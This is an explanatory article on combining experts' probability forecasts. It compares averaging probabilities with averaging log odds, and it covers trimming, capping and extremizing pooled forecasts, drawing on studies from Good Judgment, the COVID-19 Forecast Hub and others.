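Another commenter offered the lottery as a counterexample to averaging probabilities. Nine people say that a ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says 1 in 10. Averaging the probabilities gives about 1%, which would make a ticket look like a very good investment. Averaging the log odds gives about 1 in 20 million, which is still too high but low enough that a ticket would not look worth buying.

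A reply describes a different question that produces the same numbers as the lottery example. Ten people estimate the chance that they will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine look at the length of the sequence, reason that a match is very unlikely, and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. The linear pool is now too low by a factor of ten, and the log-odds pool by a factor of about two million. No formula that uses only the ten numbers can get both cases right. We know the tenth person is wrong about the lottery because we know how lotteries work, and that knowledge isn't in the numbers.

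A third argument assumes that each expert reports the true log odds plus a random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative. A commenter claimed that averaging log odds is exactly right in this case. The post's author pointed out that the claim fails even with one expert, because we should adjust the expert's report to allow for the error. The commenter withdrew the claim but kept a weaker one, that in a large panel the errors cancel out if we average log odds but not if we average probabilities.

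The weaker claim is correct, and the difference can be large. If the true probability is 1% and experts' errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 in log odds, their odds will commonly be off by a factor of seven. As the panel grows, the log-odds pool approaches 1%, but the linear pool approaches 4.4%. The linear pool is too high because an expert who errs upwards by a factor of seven says about 7%, which is 6 percentage points too high, while one who errs downwards by the same factor says 0.14%, which is less than 1 point too low.

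### Matching the pool to the score

One commenter's rule of thumb was to average whatever quantity we care about. By this rule, someone who cares about bets should average probabilities, since the value of a bet rises in proportion to the probability, and someone who cares about the log score should average log odds. Neyman and Tim Roughgarden proved a more precise version of this idea in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*. Every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no questions has a corresponding pooling rule, which is the linear pool for the Brier score and the log-odds pool for the log score.

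The link comes from how much a forecaster has riding on the outcome. Take the score that a forecast of $p$ gets if the event doesn't happen, and subtract the score it gets if the event does happen:

$$\text{Brier: } p^2-(1-p)^2=2p-1$$

$$\text{Log: } -\ln(1-p)+\ln p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A forecast's stake is the difference between its score if the event happens and its score if it doesn't. This stake increases linearly with the probability under the Brier score and equals the log odds under the log score. The pool that matches a scoring rule is the forecast whose stake equals the average of the experts' stakes, so we average probabilities for the Brier score and log odds for the log score.

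Someone who knows nothing about a question could copy an expert chosen at random. The matching pool beats this strategy by the same amount whether or not the event happens, and no other forecast guarantees as large an improvement. With Ada at 10% and Bruno at 50%, copying one of them at random gives an average Brier score of 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. Their average, 30%, scores 0.49 and 0.09, an improvement of 0.04 either way. The table shows how much better each pool does than a randomly chosen expert.

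| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log, event happens | Log, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (linear pool) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 25% (log-odds pool) | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Under the log score, a forecast of 25% is guaranteed to beat a randomly chosen expert's average score by 0.11, while a forecast of 30% is guaranteed to beat it by only 0.04. Under the Brier score, the 25% forecast does worse than a randomly chosen expert does on average if the event happens.

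The two pools differ more when the panel includes a near-certain forecast. For the five experts, the log-odds pool of 6.8% improves on the experts' average log score by 0.10 whether or not the event happens. The linear pool of 15.0% improves on it by 0.89 if the event happens, but by less than 0.01 if it doesn't. Someone who is especially worried about being surprised by an unlikely event might therefore prefer the linear pool, even under the log score.

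Neyman and Roughgarden also describe the matching pool as a compromise. If the pooled probability were the true one, the experts would be less wrong on average, as measured by the scoring rule, than if any other probability were true. The log-odds pool is therefore as sensitive as the log score to the difference between 1% and 0.1%, and the linear pool is as insensitive to it as the Brier score.

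The theorem gives a worst-case guarantee for the pool relative to a randomly chosen expert. It doesn't show that the linear pool will get the best Brier scores on real questions, where the experts' errors have patterns that the guarantee ignores. According to Neyman, the log-odds pool has typically done better than the linear pool in tests on real data.

### What should 10% and 0.1% combine to?

The LessWrong post claims that averaging log odds is never exactly right. Neyman describes a near-counterexample. The base rate is 50%, and each expert sees a normally distributed signal whose mean is some value if the event will happen and minus that value if it won't. The best pooled log odds are then a weighted sum of the experts' log odds. But for equally good experts who disagree, the ideal weights add up to more than 1, so the plain average is too cautious. In a parallel result for quantities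 such as the amount of rain, rather than yes-or-no events, a weighted sum of the plain forecasts is exactly right.

The arguments in this section rest on different assumptions about where the forecasts came from. The table applies several of them to the same two forecasts, 10% and 0.1%. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.05%, while averaging the log odds gives 1.04%.

| Assumption | Right answer | Closer average |
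|---|---|---|
| One expert is right, and the numbers don't show which | 5.05% | Linear |
| The two are typical of a large panel whose log odds scatter evenly around the truth | About 1.04% | Log-odds |
| The base rate is 10%, and the expert at 0.1% knows all that the other knows and more | 0.1% | Log-odds |
| The base rate is 0.1%, and the expert at 10% knows all that the other knows and more | 10% | Linear |
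| The base rate is 50%, and each expert has separate evidence | 0.01% | Log-odds |

In the last row, neither average is close, because the experts' evidence should be added up. External Bayesianity has no row because it concerns how a pool should change over time. It matters most to a standing panel whose members keep receiving the same news and interpret it the same way.

A planner can often find out which row fits best by asking each expert what base rate they started from and what moved them away from it. If the fifth expert started from 20%, like the others, and can point to a legal deadline that makes the event nearly impossible, even the log-odds pool's 6.8% is too high. If their 0.1% came from a model that the other four have good reason to doubt, 15% is a better forecast.

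## When does it help to trim, cap or ignore extreme forecasts?

A planner who distrusts the fifth expert's 0.1% can limit its influence under either kind of average. Trimming removes the forecast, and capping replaces it with a less extreme one. Both help when extreme forecasts are mostly mistakes, but otherwise they can discard the best information on the panel.

### How a trimmed mean works

In order, the five forecasts are 0.1%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%. A trimmed mean that drops the lowest and highest averages the other three, which gives 15.0%, or 14.5% if we average their log odds. Dropping one more from each end leaves only the median, 15%.

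| Forecasts removed | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 6.8% |
| Lowest and highest | 15.0% | 14.5% |
| All but the middle one | 15% | 15% |
| Only the lowest | 18.8% | 17.6% |
| Only the middle one | 15.0% | 5.5% |

Trimming removes the same forecasts on either scale, because converting probabilities to log odds doesn't change their order. It also makes the choice of average much less important, narrowing the gap between the two averages from 8.2 percentage points to half a point.

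The linear pool stays at 15.0% because 0.1% and 30% happen to be almost equally far from 15%. But trimming also discards the forecast of the expert at 30%, whom nobody had reason to doubt. Removing only the fifth expert would keep that forecast but raise the pooled forecast to 18.8% or 17.6%. A planner who decides whom to remove after seeing the numbers can also influence the result, which is a good reason to set the rule beforehand.

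Removing one forecast from each end protects against only one bad forecast at each end. If the expert at 10% also switches to 0.1%, one of the two low forecasts remains, and the trimmed average of log odds drops to 3.4%. The median stays at 15% unless a third expert also switches to 0.1%.

### Why trimming can correct a pool's confidence

Trimming can also help when no forecast is a mistake. Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl (2014), in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, studied forecasts of whole probability distributions, such as an economist's chances for every possible rate of inflation. They point out that a linear pool of such forecasts becomes less confident as the forecasters disagree more. The reason is a standard formula for the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of an equally weighted pool:

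$$\text{pool's variance}=\text{average variance of the forecasts}+\text{variance of their means}$$

Suppose five economists expect inflation of 2%, 2.5%, 3%, 3.5% and 4%, and each gives a distribution with a variance of 1. The variance of their means is 0.5, so the pooled distribution has a variance of 1.5, which makes it wider than any one economist's distribution.

But the average of their expectations should be more accurate than a typical economist's. Its squared error equals the economists' average squared error minus the variance of their means. If each economist's variance of 1 correctly reflects their expected squared error, the expected squared error of the average is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The pool's variance is 1.5, three times as large as it should be.

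Exterior trimming removes the forecasts with the lowest and highest means. Removing the economists at 2% and 4% lowers the pool's variance from 1.5 to 1.17, which is still too high but closer to the true value.

The opposite problem arises when forecasters are overconfident and think alike. Their distributions are too narrow, and they don't disagree enough to widen the pool. For this case Jose and colleagues suggest interior trimming, which removes the middle forecasts so that the remaining ones are more spread out. Removing the middle economist's forecast in the example would raise the variance from 1.5 to 1.63. Interior trimming can't do much for a panel whose forecasts are almost identical, because even the outermost ones are close together.

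Jose and colleagues tested trimming on the US and European Surveys of Professional Forecasters, which collect economists' probability forecasts, and found that trimmed pools can outperform the linear pool. They later applied the idea to random forests, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. Individual trees tend to mistake noise in their training data for real patterns, which makes them overconfident. The model in *Ensembles of Overfit and Overconfident Forecasts* implies that averaging such forecasts gives ranges that contain the truth too often, while taking the median gives ranges that contain it too rarely. A trimmed mean lies between the two, and it significantly improved the forests' accuracy on several known data sets.

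### Does this work for yes-or-no questions?

The argument about variances doesn't apply directly when an expert gives an event a 10% chance, because that forecast is a single number with no separate mean and variance. But Jose and colleagues also describe a version of trimming that works for such forecasts. For each possible value of inflation, they take every economist's probability that inflation will be at or below that value, remove the lowest and highest probabilities, and average the rest. At each value, this is an ordinary trimmed mean for a yes-or-no question.

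The table applies it to the five economists, assuming that their distributions are normal.

| Question | Five probabilities | Linear pool | Without lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will inflation exceed 3%? | 16%, 31%, 50%, 69%, 84% | 50% | 50% |
| Will inflation exceed 5%? | 0.1%, 0.6%, 2.3%, 6.7%, 15.9% | 5.1% | 3.2% |

Trimming has no effect when the forecasts are evenly balanced around the middle. When most are close to 0% and a few are much higher, it removes more from the high side and moves the pooled forecast closer to 0%. The reverse happens near 100%, so in both cases the pool becomes more certain. On yes-or-no questions, exterior trimming therefore often works as a mild form of extremizing.

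Powell, Satopää and colleagues, in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, compared pooling rules on 462 events from the Good Judgment forecasting tournament, with about 500 forecasters per event. Averaging only the middle fifth of the forecasts, which is close to taking the median, improved the Brier score from 0.098 to 0.084. Averaging everyone's log odds gives extreme forecasts more influence, yet it scored better still, at 0.063. The gain from trimming therefore doesn't show that the extreme forecasts were worthless.

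Powell and colleagues also tried keeping the half of the forecasts that were closest together, wherever they fell on the scale. This scored 0.073, better than keeping the middle fifth. If most people are near 0%, this method keeps their near-certain forecasts and removes the moderate ones. On the 500 school science statements used by Martinie and colleagues, keeping the middle fifth gave the same score as the plain average, 0.171.

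*Predicting replicability* offers weaker support for the median. It analyses surveys that asked people how likely published findings were to hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The median had an average absolute error of 0.412, against 0.422 for the mean. But absolute error is not a proper score, because it rewards exaggeration. Rounding every answer to 0% or 100% before averaging gave the lowest error of all the survey methods, 0.39, so the median's small advantage may come from being more extreme rather than from ignoring bad forecasts.

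### When outlying forecasts are mistakes

Ignoring outlying forecasts has helped most clearly at the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined many teams' weekly forecasts of cases and deaths for the country's public health agency. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) explain that teams occasionally submitted outlying forecasts because of software errors, wrong assumptions or oddities in the data. In February 2021, for example, Ohio's figures showed a large spike in deaths that officials later spread over earlier weeks. Teams' forecasts from the uncorrected figures differed by orders of magnitude.

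The Hub switched from the mean to the median in July 2020. In *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*, Taylor and Taylor (2022) later compared several rules over about 18 months. Each forecast was a range, such as one with a 95% chance of containing the number of deaths, and the rules combined the lower and upper ends separately. Symmetric trimming removed the lowest and highest forecasts of each end. Exterior trimming removed only the lowest lower ends and highest upper ends, which narrows the combined range, and interior trimming did the opposite. The envelope kept only the lowest lower end and the highest upper end.

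| Rule | New deaths each week | Total deaths so far |
|---|---|---|
| Median | +6.6% | +43.2% |
| Symmetric trimming | +3.8% | +39.9% |
| Interior trimming | 0.0% | +17.2% |
| Exterior trimming | −1.9% | +11.2% |
| Envelope | −252% | −318% |

The percentages show how much more accurate each rule was than the mean across the country and its states. For total deaths, the median's advantage was 8.9% in the first half of the period and 65.7% in the second. Taylor and Taylor take this as a sign of outlying forecasts. These outliers had passed the Hub's automatic checks, which rejected forecasts of more deaths than a state had people. In an earlier study of total deaths up to January 2021, they had found that the mean was generally more accurate than the median after the first ten weeks, so the median's large advantage depended on bad forecasts being submitted.

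Other studies of ranges have favored different rules. *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (Taylor and Taylor, 2020) reports that symmetric trimming beat both the mean and the median in Park and Budescu's experiments with volunteers. But in a competition with 100,000 data series, the median and interior trimming did best. One solution is to use past results to choose how to trim. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) did this with 90 forecasts of how much investors in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, could lose. The best amount of exterior trimming was usually above zero, while the best amount of interior trimming was negligible.

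Results for death counts are of little relevance to the linear pool of probabilities. Unlike a probability, a count has no upper limit, so one software error can ruin an average. Log odds have no limits either, so the results are more relevant to the log-odds pool.

### Capping and the choice of limit

Capping keeps every expert in the average, but the choice of limit matters a lot. In the five-expert example, the log-odds pool is 6.8% without a limit, 10.4% if we raise every forecast below 1% to 1%, and 13.9% with a limit of 5%. The same limits raise the linear pool only from 15.0% to 15.2% and 16.0%.

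Forecasting sites and researchers use very different limits, from 0.1% and 99.9% on Metaculus to the 1% and 99% that Friedman and colleagues used for log scores. For their log-odds pool, Powell and colleagues moved every forecast 0.1% of the way towards 50%, so that 0% became 0.05%, but they know of no principled way to choose how far to move forecasts.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, used a much tighter limit when they combined language models' forecasts on 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. They first took a weighted average of the probabilities, $\bar p$, and then applied

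$$\hat p=\max(0.05,\ \min(0.95,\ \bar p)),$$

so the final forecast was always between 5% and 95%. They did this to keep the log score finite, which a limit of 0.1% would also have done. Their main findings, about which models to combine, were much the same without the limit.

Aitchison and colleagues capped the pooled forecast, not the individual ones, so their rule would leave both 15.0% and 6.8% unchanged in the five-expert example. The table shows how the log-odds pool changes when we apply different limits to each expert's forecast instead.

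| Limit | Used by | Fifth expert says 0.1% | Fifth expert says 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.8% | 0% |
| 0.1% | Metaculus | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Move 0.1% of the way to 50% | Powell and colleagues | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| 1% | Friedman and colleagues, for scoring | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 5% | Aitchison and colleagues, for the pool | 13.9% | 13.9% |

In the last column, the pooled forecast ranges from 6.0% to 13.9% depending only on the choice of limit, which a reader might never notice. Anyone who publishes a log-odds pool of forecasts that include zeros should therefore state the limit.

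We can judge a limit by how often near-certain forecasts fail. Under the log score, raising a forecast from 0.1% to 5% improves the average score only if events given that forecast happen more than 1.3% of the time. Under the Brier score, the break-even point is about 2.6%. The Good Judgment volunteers' certain forecasts failed 16% of the time, so even a 5% limit would have improved their scores. The same limit would make an insurer's forecasts much worse if its 0.1% events happen once in a thousand times.

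Capping and trimming can also push a pooled forecast in opposite directions. In the earlier example, nine engineers give a dam a 0.1% chance of failing and a tenth gives it 10%. Their log-odds pool is 0.16%. Setting a lower limit of 1% on each forecast raises the pool to 1.3%, and a limit of 5% raises it to 5.4%, so the result mostly reflects the limit. Removing the lowest and highest forecasts lowers the pool to 0.1%, because it discards the only worried engineer's forecast. Trimming depends only on a forecast's rank, so it removes well-founded warnings as readily as typing errors.

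### When the minority is well informed

Powell and colleagues' main proposal does the reverse of trimming. Their skew-adjusted extremized mean looks for a group of forecasters far from the majority and can move the pooled forecast towards them. Unlike the "surprisingly popular" method, it needs only a list of forecasts. It has four steps:

1. Calculate the average probability, $\bar p$, and the skewness of the forecasts, which is positive when a few are far above the rest and negative when a few are far below.
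2. Subtract the skewness that we would expect from a smooth spread of forecasts with the same average and variance. This correction is necessary because forecasts that average 5% have much more room above the average than below it.
3. Take the cube root of the result, $s$. When a small minority is far from the majority, skewness grows with the cube of the distance between them, and the cube root undoes this.
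4. Calculate the pooled probability, $P$, from

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=a+b\ln\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}+c\sqrt[3]{s}.$$

Past forecasts and outcomes determine $a$, $b$ and $c$. $a$ corrects for crowds that are generally too high or too low, and $b$ extremizes the average. $c$ is positive if minorities have usually been right, which moves the pool towards the minority, and negative if they have usually been wrong, which moves it away.

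This example uses three crowds of 100 people, each with an average forecast of 27%, and the rough values that Powell and colleagues report, $a=-1$, $b=4$ and $c=2$.

| Crowd | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| 90 people say 20%, 10 say 90% | 7.5% |
| Smooth spread, no separate minority | 0.7% |
| 90 people say 30%, 10 say 0.1% | 0.04% |

A linear pool would give 27% for every crowd. All three results are far below that because the rule extremizes so strongly, but the ten people who disagree make a large difference.

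Powell and colleagues tested the rule on the Good Judgment events and the science statements, always scoring it on questions they hadn't used to choose $a$, $b$ and $c$. The table shows average Brier scores.

| Rule | Good Judgment events | Science statements |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.098 | 0.171 |
| Average of the middle fifth | 0.084 | 0.171 |
| Extremized average | 0.061 | 0.107 |
| Skew-adjusted extremized average | 0.046 | 0.098 |

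The skew-adjusted rule is best compared with the extremized average, since both rules extremize. The skew adjustment improved the score by about 25% on the tournament events and 10% on the statements. It also put the forecast on the correct side of 50% for 95% of the tournament events, up from 91%. For the statements, the two rules fell on different sides of 50% only 28 times, and the skew-adjusted rule was right in 17 of those cases, which could easily be luck.

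In both data sets $c$ was positive, so the minority tended to know something. Powell and colleagues suggest that a few people often find a decisive fact and move almost all the way to 0% or 100%, while everyone else leaves their forecasts unchanged. One of the questions on which the two rules differed most was whether Viktor Yanukovych would cease to be president of Ukraine before 10 May 2014. Powell and colleagues caution that skewness might predict outcomes for some other reason. If some forecasts were older than others, for instance, the minority might be the people who had seen the latest news.

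The rule also has practical limits. More accurate rules in this comparison tended to make larger individual errors, which the Brier score penalizes less than the log score does. As a rule of thumb, the skew adjustment also needs at least 30 past events and 30 forecasts per event. With the rough values above, the five experts' pooled forecast would be about 1 in 20,000, which planners should not rely on because it is far below even the fifth expert's 1 in 1,000.

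Satopää makes a more general case against discarding forecasts in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*. Suppose one doctor sees a patient's scan, another sees the blood test, and each gives a 90% chance that the patient is healthy. Someone who saw both results would be more than 90% sure, but every kind of average gives 90%. Satopää proves that if forecasters are calibrated, a rule whose result always falls strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts when they differ can't, in practice, use all their information. Trimming narrows that range further. After we remove the lowest and highest of the five forecasts, the pool must lie between 10% and 20%, even if the fifth expert has proof that the event won't happen.

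The proof assumes that forecasts are calibrated. People who claim certainty are often badly calibrated, so the proof is less decisive for near-certain forecasts. Satopää extends the result to forecasts with random errors that cancel out on average, but not to shared errors, such as a software fault that affects several models in the same way or experts who are overconfident in the same direction.

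### Error or knowledge?

The COVID-19 and Good Judgment results differ largely because their extreme forecasts had different sources. When a model mishandles a spike in reported deaths, its extreme forecast reflects no private information about the epidemic. But a volunteer may be nearly certain because they are one of the few who checked and found that a parliament can't vote before the deadline. Extreme forecasts are also less likely to be mistakes when many people make them. One expert in five could easily have made a typing error, but 50 people out of 500 are unlikely to have all made the same one.

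An organization with records of past forecasts can test whether trimming helps. It can collect questions on which one expert was nearly certain that an event wouldn't happen while the others gave it a chance of 10% to 30%, and count how often the event happened. If it happened about 15% of the time, the near-certain forecasts added little, and the median or a trimmed mean would have been about right. If it happened about 7% of the time, the untrimmed log-odds pool fits better, and at about 1%, even that pool gives the near-certain expert too little weight. It takes roughly 75 separate questions to tell 7% from 15% with reasonable confidence.

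The Good Judgment volunteers' failure rate of 16% covers all forecasts of 0% and 100%, including those that agreed with the crowd. So although it seems to favor trimming, it can't replace a count of the cases in which one person was certain and the others were not. The sign of $c$ in the skew-adjusted rule is closer to such a count, and in the same tournament it suggested that forecasters who were much more certain than the rest tended to know something the others didn't.

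A planner with five experts and no records has to try to find out why the fifth expert's forecast is extreme instead. If the expert misread the question or entered a figure wrongly, the planner should ask for a corrected forecast, which keeps the expert on the panel and makes trimming unnecessary.

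## When should the pooled forecast be more extreme than its members?

When experts have different evidence, as in the example of the two doctors, the right pooled forecast can lie outside the range of their forecasts, so no average of them can equal it. How far outside depends on how much evidence the experts share and on their probabilities before seeing the evidence.

Suppose two analysts forecast whether a company will go bankrupt. Both start from a 50% chance, read different documents, and arrive at 25%. Each analyst's evidence therefore divides the odds by three, from 1 to 1 down to 1 to 3. Someone who had read both sets would divide the odds by three twice, which gives 1 to 9, or 10%.

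Now suppose that only 10% of such companies go bankrupt, and both analysts know this. An analyst who starts from 10% and arrives at 25% has found evidence that triples the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3. Two such pieces of evidence raise the odds to 1:1, or 50%.

The forecasts are the same in both cases, and every average of them is 25%. The right answer is lower or higher than that depending on the probability the analysts started from. If they had read the same document, 25% would be right in both cases, because the second forecast would add no information to the first.

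### Shared and separate evidence

To turn this into a general rule, let $\ell_0$ be the log odds of the base rate, and let $e_i$ be the amount by which expert $i$'s evidence moves them. The expert then reports log odds of $\ell_i=\ell_0+e_i$. If the $n$ experts have separate evidence, Bayes' rule lets us add it up:

$$\ell_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i=\ell_0+n(\bar\ell-\ell_0),$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average of the experts' log odds. If they all have the same evidence, the right answer is $\bar\ell$ itself. Both cases fit one formula:

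$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\ell_0+d\,(\bar\ell-\ell_0)$$

This formula extremizes the log-odds pool by multiplying its distance from the base rate by $d$, the extremizing factor. This factor is 1 if the experts share all their evidence and $n$ if they share none.

Most panels fall in between. Suppose the evidence is normally distributed and, among questions with the same outcome, any two experts' evidence has a correlation of $\rho$. The right factor is then

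$$d=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

The weights in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* have the same form, on a slightly different scale.

| Correlation | 2 experts | 5 experts | 20 experts | 100 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even a modest overlap keeps the factor small. With a correlation of 0.25 it can never exceed 4, however many people join the panel.

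The forecasts alone don't reveal how much the experts' information overlaps. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, describe a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it, and it lands heads. Anyone who sees this should put the chance that the coin is two-headed at 67%. If two people report 67% after watching the same flip, the pooled forecast should also be 67%, but if each saw a different flip of the same coin land heads, it should be 80%.

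Experts' evidence can also overlap when they have seen entirely different things. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. After seeing one flip land heads, an observer should give heads a 67% chance on the next flip. Two observers who each saw a different flip land heads should together say 75%. This multiplies the log odds by about 1.6, instead of the 2 that would apply if their evidence didn't overlap. The overlap arises because both flips are evidence about the coin's bias, and even someone who knew the bias exactly would remain unsure of the next flip. Two polls of the same voters overlap in a similar way.

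### Cautious forecasters who jointly imply 0%

Sometimes even a factor of $n$ is too small. In *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, Guo, Li and Mu (2026) imagine two calibrated weather forecasters, here called Dana and Eli, who always give a probability of either 1/3 or 2/3.

| Part of the period | Dana | Eli | Share of days with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
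| Middle third | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Last third | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The last column follows from calibration alone. Eli says 2/3 only in the first third, so it must rain on two thirds of those days. Dana says 1/3 in the first and middle thirds, so it must rain on one third of those days combined. The rain in the first third already accounts for that total, so the chance of rain is zero in the middle third, where both say 1/3.

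On days when the two forecasters disagree, both averages give a 50% chance of rain, but the correct probability is 67%. Since it rains on 44% of all days, extremizing from the base rate would move the forecast in the right direction, but reaching 67% would take a factor of 4.1. The factor exceeds the number of forecasters because their evidence is complementary. On rainy days exactly one of them says 2/3, so their forecasts are negatively correlated given the outcome.

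Tang and Zhang (2026) give a similar example in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, which we can picture as three equally common groups of patients. One doctor can't tell groups A and B apart, and gives a 30% chance of disease to both and 70% to group C. A second doctor gives 10% to group A and 60% to both B and C. If both doctors are calibrated, the true rates for A, B and C must be 10%, 50% and 70%. For group A, the right pooled forecast is the second doctor's 10%, because that doctor can already identify the group.

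Someone could do these calculations without seeing any outcomes, but would need to know how often each combination of forecasts occurs. The results are also sensitive to small errors in calibration. If it rained on 38% of the days when Dana or Eli said 1/3, it would rain on about 9% of the middle days instead of none.

### Two reasons to extremize

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why averages tend to be too cautious. First, probabilities have little room to vary near 0% and 100%, so random errors there push the average towards 50%. Second, forecasters allow for their own ignorance by moving their estimates towards 50%.

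In the earlier example, random errors scatter a large panel's log odds evenly around a true probability of 1%. The linear pool comes out too high, while the log-odds pool and the median approach 1%. If the true probability were 50%, all three would approach 50%.

Each person is right to allow for what they don't know, but this leaves the group too cautious. Someone who has read one of ten relevant reports should stay fairly close to the base rate, since the other nine could point either way. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* quotes Baron and colleagues' example of a group whose members all say 60% but use different information. If five such people started from 50% and their evidence is separate, together it implies 88%, or 98% with ten people.

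| Reason | Linear pool | Median | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors near the ends of the scale | Affected | Not affected | Arguably not affected |
| Forecasters allow for their own ignorance | Affected | Affected | Affected |

The linear pool should therefore usually need a larger factor than the median. Baron and colleagues suggest using the median to help separate the two effects, since any caution left in it can't come from random errors near the ends. They extremize an average probability $p$ with the formula

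$$\frac{p^d}{p^d+(1-p)^d},$$

which multiplies its log odds by $d$, measured from 50%.

Overconfidence weakens both reasons for extremizing the pooled forecast. Overconfident people allow too little for what they don't know, so they have already done some of the extremizing. This matters most for near-certain forecasts, which were the most overconfident in the Good Judgment data.

### The logit model

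The choice of factor depends on a model of how people arrive at their forecasts. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, proposed a rule with a single adjustable number, $a$:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{a}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The log-odds pool extremized from 50% beat several widely used pooling rules on data from more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical events.

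*Extremizing with the logistic model*, a blog post, derives a similar rule. Suppose each event has a correct probability, and everyone shrinks its log odds by the same factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, then adds a random error. In a large group the errors cancel out, so the average log odds are $\lambda$ times the correct ones, and dividing by $\lambda$ recovers the correct ones. If the correct probability is 10% and $\lambda$ is 2/3, people typically say about 19%, and multiplying the average log odds by 1.5 restores the 10%.

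The rule assumes that people's errors are proportional to the log odds. According to the post, the argument for extremizing fails if everyone is too high or too low by a fixed amount, since we should then subtract or add that amount instead. The rule also assumes that people shrink their forecasts towards 50%, which is reasonable only for questions where 50% is a natural starting point.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar think forecasters disagree mainly because they know different things. They object to the idea that everyone sees a correct probability with some random error, since this implies that forecasters apply the same method to the same data and make many small mistakes.

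### The overlap model

Their alternative treats everything that could affect an event as many small pieces of information, some favorable and some unfavorable. The event happens if the favorable pieces outweigh the unfavorable ones. Each forecaster sees only some of the pieces and reports the probability they imply. The model assumes that forecasters are calibrated and that the event has a 50% chance before anyone sees any of the information.

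The table applies the model to two forecasters who both say 25%. It shows the right pooled forecast for different amounts of information and overlap.

| Share of all information that each one sees | No overlap | Half of it in common | All of it in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.6% | 18.0% | 25% |
| 30% | 3.7% | 16.6% | 25% |
| 50% | 0% | 13.5% | 25% |

The bottom left entry is zero because the two forecasters together have seen all the information. If each half of the information counts against the event, the total does too, so the event can't happen. More generally, a group should extremize more both when its members know more and when they know different things.

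Satopää and colleagues expect the right amount of extremizing to rise with the number of forecasters, their expertise and their diversity, and to fall when people work together, use the same sources or face a harder question. If five forecasters have spent an hour discussing the evidence, their pooled forecast needs little extremizing, even if they write down their individual forecasts separately.

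They also prove that, in this model, slightly extremizing an average is more likely to help than to hurt, except in special cases. It can still hurt on a particular question. The average they study resembles the log-odds pool but uses a scale based on the normal distribution.

### Where the square root of three comes from

Neyman and Roughgarden looked for a factor that would work tolerably well without knowing how the experts' evidence overlaps. They considered estimates of any quantity, such as economic growth, and assumed that the person combining them knows the base rate or historical average. They judged each method by its squared error in the worst case. Their factor for $n$ experts is

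$$d=\frac{n\left(\sqrt{3n^2-3n+1}-2\right)}{n^2-n-1}.$$

The factor used to make the average forecast more extreme is 1.29 for two experts, 1.53 for five and 1.68 for twenty, and it approaches $\sqrt3$ (about 1.73) as the group grows. In one example, growth has averaged 3% a year, and three models forecast 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%, for an average of 1.3%. Multiplying the average's distance from 3% by 1.42, the factor for three experts, lowers the forecast to 0.6%.

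The factor stays small because it has to work whether or not the experts share information. If all $n$ experts have the same information, a factor of $d$ loses a share $(d-1)^2$ of the improvement they could offer over the base rate. If their information is separate and adds up, the share lost is $(1-d/n)^2$. With five experts, a factor of 5 would lose nothing if their information were separate, but 16 times the possible improvement if it were shared. A factor of 1.67 loses 44% in both cases. In general, the two losses are equal at a factor of $2n/(n+1)$, which is always below 2. Neyman and Roughgarden's factor is somewhat lower because it also has to cover other patterns of overlap.

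With five experts, their method guarantees at least 41% of the possible improvement. The plain average guarantees 34%, and no method that ignores the base rate can guarantee more than 36%.

The guarantee requires, roughly, that each expert's information be worth less to someone who already has the others'. Suppose two people each see a separate random digit, 0 or 1, and the event happens if the digits differ. Both must say 50%, although together they know the answer, and extremizing two forecasts of 50% cannot recover it. The assumption also fails for Dana and Eli, because together they improve on the base rate four times as much as either does alone, measured by the Brier score.

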